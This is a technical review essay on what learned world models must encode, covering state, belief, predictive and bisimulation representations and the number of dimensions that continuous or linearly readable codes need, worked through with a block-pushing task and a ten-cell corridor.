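# What learned world models must encode: information, structure and number of dimensions for prediction and planning

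## What a world model is and what its dimension can mean

A world model is a learned model that represents the state of an environment and predicts how it changes, usually given an action. A robot with a good world model can test a push in the model before moving its arm, and a program that plays a video game can practise using its own predictions. Building a world model requires deciding what information to keep. A camera delivers far more detail than most tasks need, but once the model has dropped a detail, nothing that relies on the model can use it. Designers usually choose the size of a vector in advance (32 numbers in one well-known system, 192 in a recent one) and train a network to represent the state within it. A growing body of research tries to determine from the task and the data what information a model must keep, in what structure, and in how many dimensions.

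*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds three-dimensional world generators, traces the phrase "world model" to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into machine learning in papers from 1990 onward, which paired a controller that chose actions with a model of the world. The model was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one time step to the next. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) revived that design with an agent that learned to drive a simulated racing car from pixels. One network compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, a recurrent network predicted the next frame's 32 numbers, and a controller with only 867 parameters steered the car. When the controller received only the current frame's 32 numbers, the car wobbled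 and averaged 632 points. When it also received the recurrent network's memory, the average rose to 906, above the 900 needed to solve the task.

### The parts of a world model

In Push-T, a common test task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table toward a target position. The environment consists of the table, the block and the pusher (a disc, seen from above). Its state sₜ is a complete description of the situation at time step t. The robot receives only an observation oₜ of this state, here a camera image, and responds with an action aₜ, here a position for the pusher to move to. The robot's history hₜ is everything it has observed and done so far, and its policy is the rule that turns the history and a goal into the next action.

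Two probability distributions connect these pieces. The transition distribution p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the chance of each next state after an action, and the observation distribution p(oₜ | sₜ) gives the chance of each image in a given state. Adding a reward that measures progress toward the goal gives a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent has to work from images or other sensor readings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses this framework to connect world models with classical control and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward.

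Because the state stays hidden, the most an agent can work out about it is a belief state: a probability for every state that the history leaves open. Bayes' rule updates the belief in two moves, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory sets out in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). The agent first pushes its old belief through the transition distribution, then reweights each state by how well it explains the new observation:

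bₜ(s) ∝ p(oₜ | s) · Σₛ′ p(s | s′, aₜ₋₁) · bₜ₋₁(s′)

If the robot's arm hides the block just after a push, the belief spreads over the places the block may have slid to, and the next clear image narrows it again.

Nobody can compute this sum exactly except in small or specially structured problems, so a learned system approximates it. An encoder compresses the history, or in simple designs only the latest image, into a latent state z, which is a vector or a set of vectors. A dynamics model takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a rollout, a predicted sequence of latent states. Errors accumulate along the rollout because each step starts from the previous prediction. A planner proposes many action sequences, rolls each one out, and scores the final latent state with a terminal cost, such as its squared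 distance from the encoding of a goal image. The robot carries out the best sequence, observes the result and replans. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop on the block-pushing task, encoding each image as 192 numbers.

Much of the argument over what counts as a "world model" is about how the model's latent state z must relate to the world's state s.

### What counts as having one

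Researchers who study the insides of trained networks usually test for a world model by checking whether they can read the current state of the world off the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this test into a definition. Let M be a simplified picture of the world, such as the position of a robot vacuum cleaner on a floor plan. A network contains the world model M if some simple function, typically a linear one, maps the network's activations to the correct value of M. When researchers train a function to do this, they call it a probe. The restriction to simple functions is essential because a sufficiently complicated function could compute M by itself from almost any activations.

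Even a simple probe can succeed for trivial reasons, so Li and colleagues add conditions to rule these out. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the network's input. It is "emergent" only if no such function can compute M from the output either. For example, a network trained to report the sentiment of a text has to represent sentiment, so that representation would not be emergent. The model is "causal" if the output depends on it in the expected way, which researchers test by intervention, or changing the activations directly. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text.

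The "learned" condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a state found inside a trained network may already have been present in the network's input. For example, if a world's state has n coordinates and a sensor reports one number per time step, then under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive readings contains the full state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. This follows from a theorem by Floris Takens from around 1980.

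This definition does not cover the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead define a world model in terms of those effects, as any approximation of the transition probabilities whose error stays below a stated bound for every state, action and next state. They explicitly contrast this with the use of the term for representations of the state alone. A network can meet either definition without meeting the other. One that tracks where the block is, but has no information about what a push would do, meets only the first. Li and colleagues also point out that a network like Ha and Schmidhuber's, which is built solely for prediction, need not contain a world model in their sense.

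Richens and colleagues also look for the model in the agent's policy. An agent qualifies if an outsider could compute the transition probabilities from its choices alone, and they prove that this holds for any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals. Li and colleagues would object to this standard, because they find it unhelpful to call a stored list of move sequences a model of tic-tac-toe, even though a program could predict every position from it. A table with a good action for every history and goal would pass the extraction test, because the test uses only behaviour. The two standards suit different questions. Extraction from the policy is weak evidence about the size and structure of a latent state, because it shows that the information exists somewhere in the agent's behaviour but not how many coordinates carry it or how they are arranged.

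The loosest usage of "world model" covers systems that generate convincing video. World Labs sorts current systems by their output. Renderers produce images for human eyes, simulators produce a state that people and programs can compute with, and planners produce actions. A renderer's city may look flawless from a drone but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFoundry*, use a stricter definition, in which visual plausibility is neither necessary nor sufficient. They require a persistent state. An intervention must leave a trace in that state that constrains later predictions, and each new observation must revise the state. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWorldLib*, require perception, interaction and long-term memory, and therefore exclude text-to-video generation from the core tasks of world models.

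There is evidence that video generators struggle with persistence. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) reports a test of 23 of them on 9,600 videos in which something changes while the camera looks elsewhere. A cat that should have finished moving may still be on the floor when the camera returns, or it may have vanished or split into duplicates. These failures may be partly due to how the systems store the past. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes many of them as "stateless", meaning that they keep the observations themselves, or a recent window of them, and compute the next frame from those. If a system keeps every observation, its state is the entire history and grows with each frame, so its dimension means little until the history is compressed.

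The Shanghai team makes a related criticism of the World Labs scheme. Pixels, state variables and proposed actions can all be read out of one internal model, so sorting systems by output does not describe the representation itself. The team instead defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources. This definition rightly starts with the question of what to keep, but restricting it to the physical world is unnecessary, since a board game also has states and transitions. Zhu's definition is broader and accepts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in support of understanding, prediction or decisions, which includes nearly every system mentioned so far.

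*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that these disagreements can make results impossible to compare. For example, a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher judges it by whether the agent performs better. For questions about information and dimension, the most useful definition of a world model includes both a representation of the state and a prediction of how it changes. We need the prediction to tell which details of the state matter, because a detail matters if dropping it makes some prediction worse.

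### Four senses of "dimension"

Like "world model", "dimension" has several meanings. The simplest is width, the number of coordinates the designer gives the latent state. We can infer little from width alone about what the state encodes.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the latent states that actually occur can vary locally. A curled wire in a room has intrinsic dimension one because a point on it can move only forward or back, even though each point has three coordinates.

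Dimension can also mean the smallest width that allows a particular kind of code. A continuous code gives different situations different values and changes only slightly when the situation changes slightly. In a linear code, a weighted sum of the coordinates (plus a constant) must also recover each quantity of interest. The smallest width can exceed the intrinsic dimension. For example, a circle has intrinsic dimension one because it is locally a line, but a continuous code for its points needs two coordinates, since a single coordinate can't give every point a different value without jumping somewhere.

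The last measure is information in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out a situation to a stated precision. The number of bits can be unrelated to the number of coordinates. With unlimited decimal places, a single number could store five others by interleaving their digits. This code would be useless for most purposes, because a tiny change in one of the five can alter the combined number a great deal, and no computer has unlimited decimal places. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) builds on this limit, which makes every variable in a network a finite string of bits, whatever the world is like.

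### The pushed block, counted several ways

The dimension of the block-pushing task could refer to any of three numbers. The task's documentation on PyPI describes its state with five numbers: two for the pusher's position, two for the block's position, and one for the block's angle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. The latent state in the model by Maes and colleagues has 192 coordinates per image.

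The image size is the easiest to rule out because it depends on the camera. Doubling the resolution in each direction would quadruple the number to 602,112 without changing the block.

The scene has an intrinsic dimension of five, provided that the camera, lighting and table stay fixed. The images then vary in only five independent ways, however many pixels they have. A smooth encoder that takes a single image as input cannot add new directions of variation, so its latent states also vary in at most five directions, whether the latent vector has 192 coordinates or 2,000. The local dimension drops to four while the pusher rests against the edge of the block, because the pusher can then only slide along that edge. Three numbers describe the block and one gives the point of contact.

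Even the count of five depends on what one includes in the state. The version of the task that galilai-group documents has seven numbers because it includes the pusher's velocity in two directions. A single image does not show velocity, so a model has to get it from several images or from a memory. The racing car similarly drove better once its controller had more than the current frame. On this task, the predictor of Maes and colleagues uses up to three successive image codes of 192 coordinates each. Counted together, they form a latent state of up to 576 coordinates.

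The block's angle, written as a number from 0 to 2π, jumps when the block completes a full turn, so two nearly identical scenes get very different values. Replacing the angle with its sine and cosine removes the jump but raises the number of coordinates from five to six. A continuous code can still use only five if it treats the angle as a direction and one of the block's position coordinates, plus a constant, as a distance from a centre, so that the pair traces out a flat ring. Recovering the position from the ring then takes a square root, which a linear probe cannot compute. A linear probe needs at least six coordinates to recover all four position coordinates together with the sine and cosine. A similar effect may occur in practice. In the latent states of Maes and colleagues' model, linear probes recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.986 and its angle with only 0.902.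 A nonlinear probe recovered the angle with a correlation of 0.990, so the latent states contained the angle in a form that a linear probe could not fully extract.

The number of bits needed to specify the state depends on the precision. Positions in the PyPI version run from 0 to 512, so locating one coordinate to the nearest unit takes 9 bits, and an angle to the nearest degree takes about 8.5. If all combinations were equally likely, the five numbers would take about 44.5 bits in total. Measuring everything ten times as finely would add about 17 more. By comparison, 192 coordinates at 32 bits each can hold 6,144 bits, and the raw image at 8 bits per colour value takes up about 1.2 million. Replacing the T with a plain square, which looks the same after every quarter turn, would reduce the state's bit count by two but leave its intrinsic dimension at five.

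So the task has no single dimension. The 192 is a design choice, five is the number of ways still scenes can vary, six is how many numbers a convenient read-out needs, and the 44.5 bits hold for one chosen precision. A mismatch between these numbers may also hurt a model's performance. Maes and colleagues train their encoder to spread its latent states evenly in all 192 directions. Their model did worse than the models it was compared with on the simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms and its position takes only two numbers. They suspect that the encoder has trouble spreading states that vary in so few ways over so many directions.

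## Theory: which differences between situations a model must keep

How large a latent state has to be depends on which situations it has to tell apart, and that depends on the model's purpose. The theory here comes down to one rule. List the questions the model must answer, such as what the camera will show next or which action is best. Two histories may share a latent state only if every question on the list has the same answer after both. If φ is the encoder that turns a history h into a latent state, then

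φ(h) = φ(h′) only if q(h) = q(h′) for every question q on the list.

The smallest latent state merges every pair of histories that the rule allows. *Physical AI* (2026) illustrates this with a drawer. A model that only has to predict whether the drawer opens can drop the texture of the wood, but not the possibility that it is latched. The list also needs a time horizon and an error tolerance, since both affect which histories count as different.

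The running example is an agent in a corridor of ten cells with a screen on the wall. At each step the agent observes its cell number and the picture on the screen, then moves left, moves right or stays. If it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. The screen cycles through sixteen different pictures in a fixed order, whatever the agent does.

A model that has to predict everything the agent will observe must track both the cell and the picture, so it needs 10 × 16 = 160 states. If the agent only has to travel to whichever cell someone names and stop there, 10 states are enough. The model needs all ten because any cell can be the target, and the agent must stay in the target cell but move if it is in any other. If the agent only ever has to go to the right-hand end, one state is enough, because moving right is always optimal.

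### Predicting every observation

The most demanding requirement is to keep the whole belief state, a probability for every hidden state of the world. Actions can make a belief more certain even without new observations. If the corridor goes dark and each of its ten cells is equally likely, k moves to the right raise the probability of cell 10 to (k + 1)/10, so after nine moves the agent is certain that it is in cell 10.

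Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, sets out three propositions about what different latent states are good for. The first is that an exact belief state, together with known transition, observation and reward models, is enough to predict future observations and also to compute optimal values for any reward that depends on the hidden state. This is a standard result and easy to check. The expected reward of action a after history h is an average over the belief b,

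R(h, a) = Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a),

and the probability of any future sequence of observations is an average of the same kind. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, prove a matching chain of implications. A recurrent latent state that predicts rewards and observations also predicts its own next value, and one that predicts rewards and its own next value also determines the optimal values. Neither implication holds in reverse in general. The proposition does require that the hidden states include whatever the reward depends on.

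Belief states have the drawback that someone has to specify the hidden states first. Littman, Sutton and Singh, in *Predictive Representations of State*, showed in 2001 how to do without them. They define a test t as a sequence of actions and observations, a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on. Its prediction P(t | h) is the probability of getting those observations in that order if the agent takes those actions after history h. A predictive state representation is a vector of predictions for a few chosen tests,

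p(h) = [P(t₁ | h), …, P(t_q | h)],

from which one can compute the prediction for every other test. In the linear version each of these is a weighted sum of the chosen ones.

Littman and colleagues prove that the linear version never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP has states. Each test has a probability of success from each of the n hidden states. These probabilities form a vector, and the test's prediction is their average weighted by the current belief. At most n such vectors can be linearly independent, so the predictions for n well-chosen tests determine the predictions for all the others.

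Their example is a row of five positions. A "float" action moves the system one position left or right at random, and a "reset" action sends it to the far right. The observation is always 0 unless the system is reset when already at the far right, which gives a 1. Right after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. That chance falls to 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and continues toward 0.2. No fixed window of recent observations is enough to predict this, because the number of floats since the last reset can be arbitrarily large. A belief state uses five probabilities. Two predictions are also enough to identify the situation, the chance of a 1 from resetting now and the chance of a 1 from floating once and then resetting. However, the rule for updating those two is nonlinear, and the linear version needs five tests.

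The causal states of Crutchfield and Shalizi apply the merging rule directly to histories. Two histories belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow. *Computational Mechanics* (1999) proves that causal states are sufficient for accurate prediction, minimal and unique. With actions included, the condition becomes

P(future observations | future actions, h) = P(future observations | future actions, h′)

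for every sequence of future actions. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove that every model whose state contains only information from the past reduces to these same causal states once one merges the states that behave alike. A complete record of the history and an exact belief state therefore shrink to the same thing, which in the corridor is the 160 combinations of cell and picture.

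The restriction to information from the past matters because a simulator can be much smaller than a predictor. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, describe a world with one hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with a fair coin flip, the other leaves it alone, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. Simulating this world takes only two states, but predicting it takes infinitely many, because a long run of readings of an unchanged bit can make the odds on its value ever more extreme.

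If the corridor's screen instead shows pictures drawn at random, each independent of the earlier ones, the agent's observations are as varied as before, but the current picture carries no information about later ones. Two histories that end in the same cell then give the same predictions whatever the screen shows, so full prediction needs only 10 states. The model still has to give each picture a probability of 1/16 at the next step, but that probability never changes, so the model doesn't need to remember earlier pictures.

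This reduction applies to predicting the next observation, not to reconstructing the current one. Ni and colleagues treat these as separate conditions, although in practice reconstruction is often used in place of prediction. A network that must reconstruct its current input from the latent state needs all 160 states, even when the pictures are random. Ha and Schmidhuber's driving agent, which Kim places among the reconstruction-heavy designs, must therefore encode even details of the frame that are irrelevant to the future.

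### Predicting rewards and values

Bisimulation, in its usual form in reinforcement learning, takes observations off the list and keeps rewards. Two states s and s′ are bisimilar if, for every action a,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every group C of bisimilar states.

Suppose the agent earns one point for every step that begins in cell 10. By the first condition alone, cells 1 to 9 would form one group, since none of them gives a reward. But a move to the right leads from cell 9 to cell 10, which gives a reward, and from cell 8 to a cell that does not, so cell 9 has to split off. Then cell 8 splits off for the same reason, and so on until each of the ten cells is its own group. The screen never causes a split. If the model only had to predict the reward for the current step and the next two, it would need just four groups: cell 10, cell 9, cell 8 and all the rest.

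Rosas and colleagues define bisimulation for outcomes in general, which may combine observations with a reward. In the cycling corridor, counting the pictures as outcomes brings the number back to 160. Whether two situations are bisimilar therefore depends on which outcomes are counted.

Rewards also prevent a degenerate solution. As Ni and colleagues note, a latent state that only has to predict its own next value can be a constant, because a constant is perfectly predictable. The reward may enter indirectly, though. Let Q*(z, a) be the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in latent state z and acts optimally afterwards, with rewards shrinking by a factor γ per step of delay. If the latent state determines Q* and predicts its own next value z′, then the expected reward follows by subtraction:

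r(z, a) = Q*(z, a) − γ · E[maxₐ′ Q*(z′, a′)].

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare whole models instead of pairs of states. For a policy π and a function v that gives every state a value, the Bellman operator computes the expected reward of one step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ · v(S′)].

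For a given set of policies and set of functions, a model is value equivalent to the real environment if both give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. It can be wrong about everything else. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, and with enough of them only the true model is left.

We can count how much freedom this leaves in the cycling corridor. With 160 states and three actions, a transition model needs a distribution over next states for each of 480 state-action pairs, which comes to 159 × 480 = 76,320 free numbers. Suppose the model must be right for all policies, but only for functions that depend only on the cell. For each pair, it must put all its probability on the correct next cell but can divide that probability freely among the sixteen pictures, which leaves 15 × 480 = 7,200 numbers free. Grimm and colleagues'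 general upper bound, |S|(|S||A| − mk) for m independent policies and k independent functions, gives 72,000 here. It is much looser because it does not use the fact that the corridor's moves are deterministic. If the functions can also depend on the picture, no freedom remains. If instead the only policy is "always move right", the model's predictions about moving left can be anything.

This freedom is useful when a model is too small to capture everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can select a model that is not value equivalent, even when the same class of models contains one that is. For example, a model with only sixteen states could use all of them to represent the screen. Grimm and colleagues think value equivalence underlies the success of several systems, including the game-playing program MuZero.

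*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) points out that a model can encode a coordinate that matters for the task and still predict incorrectly how it changes. For example, the latent state may contain the agent's exact cell while the dynamics model moves the agent two cells at a time.

### Keeping only the best action

Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* distinguishes five levels of abstraction. From finest to coarsest, they preserve the one-step model (as bisimulation does), the values of all policies, the optimal values, the best action with its value, and the best action alone. Planning in the reduced model gives an optimal policy at the first four levels but can fail to do so at the fifth.

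In the corridor with a reward in cell 10, for example, an agent that already has the policy "move right" needs only one state to carry it out. But in a model with a single state, every action leads back to that state and earns the same average reward, so a planner has no reason to prefer right to left.

### When the reward depends on something unobserved

Kim's second proposition is that predictive sufficiency does not imply control sufficiency. Kim derives it from value equivalence and bisimulation, but Baisero and Amato (2021) give a more direct proof in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*. In a world with many states and only one possible observation, every prediction about observations is certain, so the predictive state never changes, but the reward can depend on the hidden state in any way.

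Baisero and Amato also work through a less extreme case, a corridor of five cells in which an agent picks up a load at one end and delivers it at the other. The world has ten hidden states, but five predictions are enough to forecast all future observations, because what the agent observes does not depend on whether it is carrying a load. The closest reward function that a linear predictive state can express gives half a point at either end, loaded or not. The best policy for that reward is to walk to one end and stay there. Over episodes of 100 steps, this policy earned 0.6 points on average, compared with 4.5 for the correct policy and 1.2 for random moves. Of the 63 standard test problems that Baisero and Amato examined, 8 had rewards that the predictive state could not represent accurately.

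The same thing happens in the ten-cell corridor if the task is to carry parcels from the left end to the right end and the agent can't observe the parcel. To choose well, the agent needs one bit that records whether it is carrying a parcel. The 160-state model predicts every observation perfectly but doesn't include that bit.

The proposition is therefore correct, but this counterexample depends on the reward being hidden. If the agent observes its reward, or if the reward is a function of what it observes, then a state that predicts all observations under all actions also predicts the rewards, and histories with the same predictions have the same optimal values. Littman and colleagues left reward out because they were concerned only with prediction. Baisero and Amato add expected rewards to the list of predictions, which gave policies as good as the optimal ones on all six of the affected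 problems they could solve. In the block-pushing task, success depends only on positions that the camera shows. A state that predicted every future image exactly would therefore contain enough information for planning, and a planning failure there needs another explanation.

### What passive data leave open

The third proposition is that a model trained only to predict what happened can be wrong about what other actions would have done. If an agent always moves right, recordings of it, however long, are equally consistent with a corridor in which moving left works normally and one in which moving left opens a trapdoor.

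Recordings can also be misleading. Suppose the recorded agent moves right whenever the screen shows an even-numbered picture and left whenever it shows an odd-numbered one. A model trained on the recordings without action labels can predict the next cell perfectly from the current cell and picture, as if the screen moved the agent. Those predictions fail once the agent chooses its moves differently.

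Kim rests this proposition on a standard result in causal inference. Baltieri and colleagues show that it also affects the size of the model. They connect their hidden-bit world to a controller that leaves the bit alone for at most two steps before replacing it. Predicting under arbitrary actions still takes infinitely many states, but predicting only what this controller and this world do together takes five, plus a sixth for behavior the controller never produces. A small latent state in a trained network may therefore describe the environment combined with one narrow way of behaving, so it does not show that the environment is simple.

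*Causal blankets* (2020) notes that causal states are guaranteed to support conclusions about interventions only if the system is fully observed. If some variables are hidden, the states may only record which pasts help to predict which futures. The effects of actions can still be learned from data that include every action in every situation, provided hidden factors did not influence the choice of action. Without such data, the model has to rely on assumptions about what causes what.

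### Distractions the agent cannot control

Researchers call variation that the agent can't affect exogenous noise. The standard formal treatment, the exogenous block MDP, splits the state into a part s that responds to actions and a part ξ that changes by itself:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ).

In the corridor, s is the cell and ξ is the picture. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) allows the exogenous part to be arbitrarily large. If a television replaced the sixteen pictures, full prediction could require an enormous number of states, but the controllable part would still have ten states.

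AC-State, the method in that paper, trains an encoder to help guess the agent's action from two observations, one from before the action and one from some steps later. The picture is useless for this guess, so the encoder can drop it. This holds only if the agent did not use the screen to choose its actions. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) gives a simple example in which AC-State fails even in this formal setting. Because the same world may split into s and ξ in more than one valid way, it aims for the split with the fewest controllable states.

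A bigger problem is that things the agent can't control can matter. A driver can't change a traffic light but needs to keep track of it. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) explicitly states the necessary assumption that ξ has no effect on the reward. If the corridor's right-hand end gave a reward only during the first eight pictures and the left-hand end only during the other eight, the agent would have to keep track of the screen.

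Recent methods differ in what they require the latent state to keep. *CF-JEPA* (2026) divides the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts and plans with only the controllable part, which is safe only if everything relevant is controllable. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) requires the latent state to keep everything that predicts reward, including the location of a goal the agent can't move. That seems the better criterion when a reward is available, though it doesn't ensure that the latent state keeps details no reward has depended on yet. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains a bisimulation encoder without predicting rewards, and its planner handled changed backgrounds and moving distractors. DINO-WM, an earlier world model with latent states ten times as large, failed to reach the goal after a background change.

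In theory, random distractions are the easiest to leave out of a predictive state, but an encoder still has to learn to ignore them, and they can be the hardest to deal with in training. Some systems learn from videos without action labels by inferring an "action" that explains the change from each frame to the next. *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains that distractors spoil this because the model has to predict the whole next frame, including changes that no action caused. A screen that cycles through pictures should do limited harm, because each picture follows from the one before. If the pictures are random, the model can predict the next one only if the inferred action contains it. In the benchmarks of *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, greyscale video distractions added little difficulty, while random noise on the pixels remained challenging.

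### The price of discarding

A latent state that is minimal for one goal may not be enough for another. The one-state code for reaching the right-hand end is not enough for stopping at cell 4. The ten-state code is enough for that, but not for a reward that depends on the picture.

Walsh and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a grid world with two extra variables, a colour and a counter. To preserve the optimal values, a model must keep the colour and both coordinates of the agent's position, because the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. It needs only the two coordinates to preserve the best action and its value, and only one to preserve the best action alone. When they applied that one-coordinate code to new tasks of the same family, planning gave suboptimal policies. Their transfer method keeps every variable that at least one earlier task needed. The method's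 guarantee depends on having seen many tasks, and they concede that an unusual new task may need a variable that no earlier task needed.

Kim argues that preserving more does not make a latent state better, because irrelevant details take up limited capacity, and Grimm and colleagues' result about model fitting supports this. How much this matters depends on the distraction. In the corridor, dropping the picture saves 4 bits out of about 7.3, which hardly justifies the risk if a later goal might involve the screen. With a television on the wall, the saving would be far larger. The wider the range of possible goals, the less a designer can safely drop. If the goal can be any combination of cell and picture, the model needs all 160 states again, and it would need more to track an unobserved parcel.

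## Theory: how many dimensions the necessary information takes

The number of coordinates a model needs depends on more than which situations it has to tell apart. With unlimited precision, one coordinate is always enough, as the trick of interleaving digits showed. Gutman and Śpiewak (2018), in *Metric mean dimension and analog compression*, note that any set of points in an n-dimensional cube has a one-to-one map into the interval from 0 to 1. The count becomes meaningful only when we restrict the encoder or the decoder, for example by requiring that a small change in the code changes the decoded state only slightly. Such restrictions also make a code robust to noise, so they are reasonable for a network that computes with rounded numbers.

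A number of dimensions means little without the conditions on smoothness, noise or read-out that go with it. *Lossless Analog Compression* (Alberti, Bölcskei and colleagues, 2018) constructs a set of points on a smooth surface that has positive area, yet a single weighted sum of the coordinates gives every point a different value. The set has to be full of gaps, because no continuous function can give every point on a solid patch of surface a different value. If the surface is real analytic (near each point, a power series describes it exactly), no set of positive area has this property, even one with gaps, and two numbers are necessary.

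### Continuous codes

Suppose the code must be continuous and must give different states different values. An m-dimensional manifold is a space that looks like ordinary m-dimensional space close up, as the surface of a ball looks like a plane. Hassler Whitney proved that every smooth m-dimensional manifold fits into 2m coordinates without crossing itself. With 2m + 1 coordinates, an arbitrarily small adjustment turns any continuous map into a valid code. Roughly, this is because two states collide only if they agree in all N coordinates, which is N conditions, and a pair of states has only 2m degrees of freedom. A typical map therefore has no collisions once N exceeds 2m.

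Both numbers are for the worst case. For the still scenes of the block-pushing task, m = 5, so Whitney's theorem guarantees a code with ten coordinates, but the flat-ring construction described earlier needs only five.

Takens' theorem, the earlier result about windows of 2n + 1 sensor readings, is a similar bound. In the general version stated in *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak, 2018), k successive readings determine the state if k is more than twice the dimension of the set of states. This holds for almost every small adjustment of the sensor, provided not too many states repeat after a few steps. The dimension here is the box-counting dimension, which is d if covering the set with balls of diameter δ takes roughly δ⁻ᵈ of them. It need not be a whole number, so the theorem also covers the fractal sets on which chaotic systems settle. The paper also proves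 that if we accept failures with probability zero, k only has to exceed the dimension itself. A five-dimensional system then needs 6 readings instead of 11.

For example, take a wheel that turns by a fixed angle ω per step, and a sensor that reports the horizontal position of a mark on its rim, cos θ. One reading leaves two candidates, θ and −θ. The next reading is

cos(θ + ω) = cos θ · cos ω − sin θ · sin ω,

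which reveals sin θ unless ω is a multiple of a half turn. So two readings are enough, although the general guarantee for every state is three.

The formula also shows that noise matters more when the wheel barely turns between readings, because recovering sin θ then means dividing by a tiny sin ω, which magnifies any sensor error. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) points out that Takens' theorem does not rule out this problem, because a window of readings may place close states far apart and distant states close together. A long enough window may therefore contain the state in a form that a learned encoder cannot use. These theorems also assume a system that runs without outside input, so an agent would have to include its own actions in the window.

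### Joints and orientations

A robot arm with two joints that can both turn full circle has two degrees of freedom, the angles θ and φ. Its possible positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn.

Two coordinates are not enough for a continuous code of the torus. From any point on it, one can move a little in every direction along the surface, so a continuous one-to-one copy in the plane would be a region without an edge. The copy would also have to be closed and bounded, and every closed, bounded region of the plane has an edge. Three coordinates are enough, as the doughnut itself shows. If R is the radius of the ring and r the radius of the tube, with R larger than r, the code is

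x = (R + r cos φ) cos θ, y = (R + r cos φ) sin θ, z = r sin φ.

A linear probe can read sin φ from z, but it cannot read cos φ, because that requires computing √(x² + y²). For a linear probe to recover the sines and cosines of both angles, the code needs four coordinates. An arm with k freely turning joints has a continuous code with k + 1 coordinates, but it needs 2k if a linear probe must recover every sine and cosine. With six joints, the continuous code takes 7 coordinates and the linearly readable one takes 12.

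If mechanical stops keep each joint from completing a full turn, the possible positions form a rectangle, and the two angles suffice as a continuous code.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that a continuous code for all orientations of a rigid object in space needs at least five coordinates, although the object can rotate in only three independent ways. They define a representation as an encoder g from orientations to vectors and a decoder f such that f(g(x)) = x, and call the representation continuous if g is continuous. Five coordinates are needed because the set of all orientations has the same topology as three-dimensional real projective space, which can be embedded in Euclidean space of five dimensions but not four.

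This rules out the most popular codes. Quaternions use four numbers, and the quaternions q and −q represent the same orientation, so any rule for choosing between them must be discontinuous somewhere. Zhou and colleagues instead propose using the six numbers in the first two columns of the 3 × 3 rotation matrix. The decoder makes these columns perpendicular and unit length, then computes the third from them. A further construction reduces the six numbers to five.

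They also tested whether continuity matters in training. When a network had to encode and reproduce orientations, the discontinuous codes gave mean errors as much as 6 to 14 times higher than the continuous ones. Even after training had converged, their errors at some orientations exceeded 170 degrees, close to the maximum possible. *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) gives a plausible reason. Near a jump, an output that is almost right counts as badly wrong, so training keeps pushing the network toward other wrong answers. More coordinates did not guarantee smaller errors, since predicting all nine entries of the matrix gave larger errors than the six-number code.

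These experiments forced the network through one specific small code. A latent state with 192 coordinates has room for a continuous code of many joints and orientations, so topology is unlikely to limit it. Topology matters when someone shrinks the latent state to its intrinsic dimension, because the code may then have to be discontinuous.

### Linear codes for beliefs and predictions

A belief over n hidden states takes n − 1 numbers, because the probabilities sum to one and the last follows from the rest. In the corridor with the cycling screen, that is 159 numbers for the 160 combinations of cell and picture. An agent that always observes both never has an uncertain belief, so only 160 isolated latent states occur. Isolated points have intrinsic dimension zero, and a single coordinate could number them from 1 to 160. But if a weighted sum has to recover the probability of each combination,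 the code still needs 159 coordinates. (Coding independent parts of the world separately can reduce this number a great deal.)

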